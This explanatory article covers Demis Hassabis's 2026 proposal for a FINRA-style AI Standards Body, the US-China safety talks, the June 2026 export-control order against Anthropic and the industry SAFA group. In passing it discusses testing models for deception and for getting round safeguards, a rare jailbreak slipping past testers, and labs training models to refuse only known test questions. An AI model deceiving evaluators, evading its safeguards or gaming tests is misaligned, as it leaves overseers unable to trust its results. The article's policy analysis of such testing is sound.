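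*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that more than 85 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, which was again non-binding. One participant saw hardly any Chinese delegates, because the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year. Brookings, an American policy institute, thought the US endorsement might show openness to voluntary cooperation. If so, Hassabis might get minimum standards as a shared voluntary commitment, similar to the one Google signed in Seoul.

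### What minimum standards would do

Hassabis has asked for less over time. In 2023 he wanted international agreement on how to develop and regulate AI responsibly. At Davos in January 2026, he called for worldwide consensus on minimum standards for safety and deployment. He called this "vitally needed, because it's going to affect all of humanity", as quoted in Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*.

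He has mostly not said what these standards should contain, but the risks he describes suggest some of it. In the CNBC interview he listed present-day harms, such as deepfakes and bias, along with misuse and loss of control. Chinese and American leaders disagree deeply about the present-day harms, since they have very different ideas of what counts as misinformation. They agree more on the other two, since neither government wants a terrorist group to get help with a biological weapon, and neither wants a model that its own developers cannot control. A minimum standard could therefore require developers to test for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, protect the weights of models that have them, and show that people can still correct or shut down a system that acts on its own. "Good use cases" would be a poor basis for a treaty, because each government thinks its own military uses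 are good.

A hypothetical example shows why Hassabis wants both countries included. Suppose there are six frontier labs, four American and two Chinese, and each independently has a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. The annual chance of at least one disaster is about 11.4%. Strict American rules that cut the risk at each American lab to 0.5% would lower the total to 5.9%. A much weaker standard that cut the risk to only 1% per lab, but applied to all six, would produce about the same total. American rules alone could never bring the total below about 4%, which is the combined risk from the two Chinese labs.

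In this example, strict American rules alone still remove nearly half the risk. The total is lowest, at 3.9%, if Chinese labs also meet the weaker standard. The actual risks are unknown, and strict rules in one country might tempt labs elsewhere to rush to catch up. That possibility strengthens the case for including China.

### Why agreement is hard

In a discussion that Fortune (2026) published in April, Hassabis said that cooperation on safety was needed, "although that's very hard with geopolitics as it is today". The main obstacle is that both governments see AI as a source of military and economic power. Each may suspect the other of using safety talks to slow it down or to learn its secrets. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue for talks because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses.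 China can hope to learn as much about the United States from the same talks.

American export controls, which keep the most advanced chips from Chinese buyers, add to the mistrust. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, a summary of the Davos panel, reports that both Hassabis and Amodei support limits on chip sales, partly to gain time for safety work, though Amodei is much better known for advocating them. The controls may well gain that time if the leading labs spend it on testing. They also give China a reason to see American calls for restraint as part of an effort to hold it back, and to build its own chips, which American rules can't restrict. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for safety commitments, but it would then give up some of the lead they protect.

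### The talks in late 2026

Despite these obstacles, the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of AI safety talks, Chow reported. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, he and Donald Trump set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

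On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the agenda item closest to Hassabis's minimum standards, because two countries that test for the same things could later agree on what counts as a failure. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the talks "a work in progress" with nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

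Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions and extended them to Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This limits how armed forces use AI but not what labs can build or release. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but Bessent did not mention one when he listed what the trip had achieved. At the same gathering, Trump spoke against global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects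 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

By early December, the US and China had a channel for reporting accidents, an understanding about military decisions and a plan to compare testing methods. They had no common test that a model must pass before release, and no way to check each other's labs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

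## The 2026 proposal for a US-led standards body

The summits left frontier labs free to decide whether anyone else tests their models before release. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed that the United States act first by setting up a body that would test frontier models and could later keep unsafe ones off the American market. A month earlier, with no such body in place, the US government had forced a lab to withdraw two models, and the resulting confusion strengthened his case.

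### The June 2026 intervention

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explained. The scheme was voluntary, and the law firm Alston & Bird noted that the order expressly disclaimed any power to make developers get a licence or advance clearance.

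Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export-control law, which normally keeps sensitive technology from foreign buyers. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. The company reportedly had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The government had not published the letter when lawyers analysed the case in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It withdrew the order on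 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Axios reported that Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating without an established procedure. Hoping to avoid the same situation, OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, then released it publicly in July after testing with the Commerce Department. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". It is good evidence for a standing procedure, because Anthropic had no published test to pass. But his plan would leave the government's export-control power in place, so a lab could pass every test and still receive such a letter.

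By then, Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials. He described the administration's response as very positive and wanted the new body to be working before the end of 2026.

### The model from finance

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, takes the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as its main model. FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and members' fees cover most of FINRA's costs. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel those that break the rules. An expelled firm can no longer trade securities for the public.

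The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The industry pays for its own inspectors and supplies much of the expertise, while the government has final authority. This system depends on compulsory membership, since a firm that could leave FINRA and keep trading would have little reason to accept a fine.

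### How the Standards Body would work

Hassabis's Standards Body would also be a private or partly private organisation under federal oversight. He told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on its board, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They would sit alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the funding, which would have to be large because the body would compete with the labs for expert staff and need a great deal of computing power for its tests.

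The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tasks for comparing models, and set a threshold on each. A model that reached certain thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab". Measuring ability makes more sense than measuring the computing power used in training, since developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Frontier Labs would be encouraged to publish model cards, protect their systems against intruders, vet key staff and fund enough safety research.

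The thresholds would change as models improved, which could create a gap in testing. Suppose a model must solve 60 of 100 hard hacking tasks to count as Frontier-class in 2026, and the body raises the figure to 90 in 2028 because most new models solve 80. A 2028 model that solves 80 would not be tested, although it would be better at hacking than many of the models tested in 2026. That might be acceptable in cybersecurity, because defenders will also have better tools. It would be harder to justify in biology, because vaccines take much longer to develop than software patches. Hassabis told Axios that open-source models might have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months. The body could close the gap by adding fixed thresholds for the worst dangers.

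The body would test the abilities of frontier-class models in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, working with federal agencies and the US National Labs on national security matters. It would also test whether models deceive people or try to get round their own safeguards. Finally, it would check that labs followed practices such as marking AI-generated images and keeping a model's written reasoning readable to people, so that testers can see how it reached an answer.

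Hassabis suggested revising the tests about every three months at first. The labs would help write the early ones, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret ("held-out" tests), because a lab that knows the questions can train for them. A lab wants a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge, so it could teach its model to refuse the exact questions in the test while the model still answered similar ones. Outside auditors would help with testing and new benchmarks, making the body less dependent on the labs for expertise.

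### One model's path to release

Suppose a lab plans to release a new model on 31 March. The model solves 72 of the 100 hacking tasks, above the threshold of 60, so the lab gives the Standards Body access on 1 March. The testers try to make the model explain how to produce a dangerous virus. It nearly always refuses, but one kind of request gets past its safeguards about once in a thousand attempts.

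The testers may easily miss a flaw that rare. In 300 attempts, they have only about a 26% chance of seeing it even once. They need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance, and they must repeat the tests for many kinds of request and many dangers. The cost rises quickly when each attempt is a long task for an AI agent, so Hassabis's demand for substantial funding is important.

If the testers found the flaw on 20 March during the voluntary stage, they would tell the lab, which could fix the model, postpone the release or go ahead on 31 March regardless. The essay gives the body no power to stop the release at this stage, and does not mention whether the body could publish its findings. A lab that took three weeks to fix the flaw would lose that time to any rival that ignored a similar warning.

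Once the tests became mandatory, the lab could not deploy the model in the United States until the model passed. The lab would fix the model and resubmit it, and if it passed on 21 April, the release would be three weeks late. The lab's rivals would face the same rule, so it would fall much less far behind them by being cautious. If someone found a serious flaw after release, the lab would have to work with the standards body to fix it.

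Hassabis wrote that this second stage "could quickly follow" once the tests had proved "effective and robust". He did not say who would decide whether they had. One possible check is to give the testers models with deliberately hidden flaws and count how many they find. The second stage may take longer than he suggests, because Trump's June order disclaims the power to require clearance. FINRA's authority comes from a law, so Congress would probably have to pass one for the Standards Body too.

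### Which models the rules would cover

The proposal would exempt models below the thresholds, which would spare most start-ups and university researchers. It would cover all models above the thresholds, including foreign and open-weight models. A Chinese lab that wanted to sell a Frontier-class model to American customers would have to pass the same tests as Google.

The rule would be hardest to apply to open models. The government could stop American cloud companies from offering an open model that had failed testing, but it could not easily stop people from downloading the model from a foreign website. Testing before release matters most for open models because developers cannot recall published weights, but the requirement would be hardest to enforce against foreign developers.

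The essay covers release and deployment but does not mention models that a lab uses only internally. This is a serious omission, given that Hassabis worries about systems that improve themselves. A lab could use such a system to build its successor for months before selling either, and a thief could steal it in the meantime. Extending the tests to internal use would close the gap, but the standards body would then need some way of learning that a model existed and access to the lab's most secret work.

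The proposal is just as vague about industry-wide slowdowns. The body could coordinate one among the Frontier Labs "if deemed necessary", but Hassabis did not explain whether the board or the government would decide, what evidence would justify it or what would happen to a lab that refused. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could also break antitrust law unless the government supervised it. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) discussed the essay alongside "Plan A", a proposal by some influential researchers for countries to coordinate in delaying superintelligence. Plan A's main purpose is delay, which Hassabis would use only if necessary.

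### Amodei's alternative

Axios reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted binding rules, but preferred an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block unsafe models. The FAA must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. After the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law, according to EIN Presswire.

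In the mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan, the two plans would affect a lab in much the same way, since either could keep a model off the market. They differ mainly in who decides. An agency created by Congress would have clear legal authority from the start and not depend on the labs for money. The Standards Body could start sooner, pay higher salaries and change its tests without going through the government's usual procedures. If AGI is only a few years away, starting sooner is a large advantage, provided the voluntary stage does not become permanent.

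A government agency can also come to rely on the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Both plans would need testers who understand frontier models well enough to disagree with their developers.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to Hassabis's plan is that the labs would end up controlling their regulator. Tom Wheeler argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that the labs' own rules are not enough to make them act in the public interest. Graham Steele (2026), in *AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concluded from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Hassabis could reply that he asked for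 public oversight, an independent majority on the board and, eventually, tests written without the labs' involvement.

That answer is good on paper, but FINRA is not an entirely reassuring precedent. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, and the SEC also missed it despite repeated tips. The Standards Body would also have far fewer members than FINRA to fund it. If five labs shared the cost equally, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget. A compulsory fee would remove that threat, but the body could not charge one during the voluntary stage.

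In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Hassabis's exemption answers part of this objection, and Hassabis told Axios that being designated a Frontier Lab would carry prestige. But a small company that crossed the threshold would have to pay for lawyers and security staff, so free testing would help it more than prestige.

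Open-source developers would have seats on the board, but their models might still fail the body's tests more often than closed models. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so a fair test of an open model would have to be run with its safeguards removed. This stricter test would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also favour companies that keep their weights private, including Google.

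Foreign governments might object to an American body setting the rules. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which the Government of the Netherlands published in November 2026, the participating countries declared that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. Hassabis replies that the American tests would be a starting point for shared standards. European governments could accept that if they had a say in later versions. But the EU already has its own AI Act, and the June order had just shown that Washington could cut off foreign users overnight.

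The proposal would be harder to apply to Chinese labs. Access to American customers gives the United States some influence over foreign labs, but much less over Chinese labs that sell mainly at home. Chinese labs would also have to show their models to American security agencies before release. Some might still agree in order to sell in the American market, since a lab that planned to publish its weights anyway would give up only a few weeks of secrecy.

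### From the White House to the labs

The government seemed interested at first. Six days after the essay, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, and that its success would depend on the details of its design.

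The White House drafted an executive order. 李, summarising a report by the technology news site The Information in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, wrote that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Hadas Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. Huang said that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science", and Trump called warnings about AI "hoaxes". The case for testing models' hacking abilities does not depend on whether Huang is right about extinction. Nvidia would also lose sales in a slowdown, which is a reason to examine Huang's argument as closely as people examine Hassabis's.

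According to 李, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together on an idea from Hassabis's proposal. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight. The group's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

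### How SAFA differs from the essay

The table compares Hassabis's proposal with the plans for SAFA described in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (李 and Stan, September 2026).

| | Standards Body | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Yes, on the FINRA model | None |
| Leadership | Board with an independent majority | Candidates under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific advisers |
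| Models covered | All above the thresholds, including foreign and open models | Thresholds still to come; Meta and many open-source developers probably outside the first round |
| Testing | By the body, with federal agencies and the National Labs | Support for outside testers; no decision on whether SAFA will test models itself |
| Outside auditors | Encouraged | Certified by SAFA |
| After release | Labs help to fix critical flaws | Rules for reporting safety and security incidents |
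| Power to block a model | In the US market, after the voluntary stage | No announced enforcement powers |
| Slowdown | Body could coordinate one | Not among the reported functions |
| Start | Before the end of 2026 | End of 2026 or early 2027 |

SAFA's incident rules would be more specific than anything in the essay, and SAFA would also spell out how labs should carry out their existing safety promises. But it lacks the government oversight that was supposed to make the tests binding. Leaving out Meta would also weaken it, because member labs would have no assurance that a major competitor was following the same rules.

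SAFA's relationship with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, was also unsettled. 李 reported that some members of the working group thought CAISI had too few resources and wanted to add further tests to its work. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) described a Commerce Department centre called CAISSI, apparently CAISI under a new name. Officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Those concerns matter for Hassabis's plan because federal oversight is a weaker safeguard if the overseers answer to politicians who want faster releases.

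On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed a separate voluntary accord that Trump called "morally binding". According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company promised to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them and have a board committee review the results. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed, so the accord covers companies that SAFA may not, but it is less demanding because an auditor who checks a company's controls need not test its models against a common standard.

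A White House task force on AI began work in October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to consider how the government should respond. It commissioned a report on the risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Ashley Gold, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that in December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The three labs do not appear to have announced SAFA's launch by then, when Hassabis's target date was less than four weeks away.
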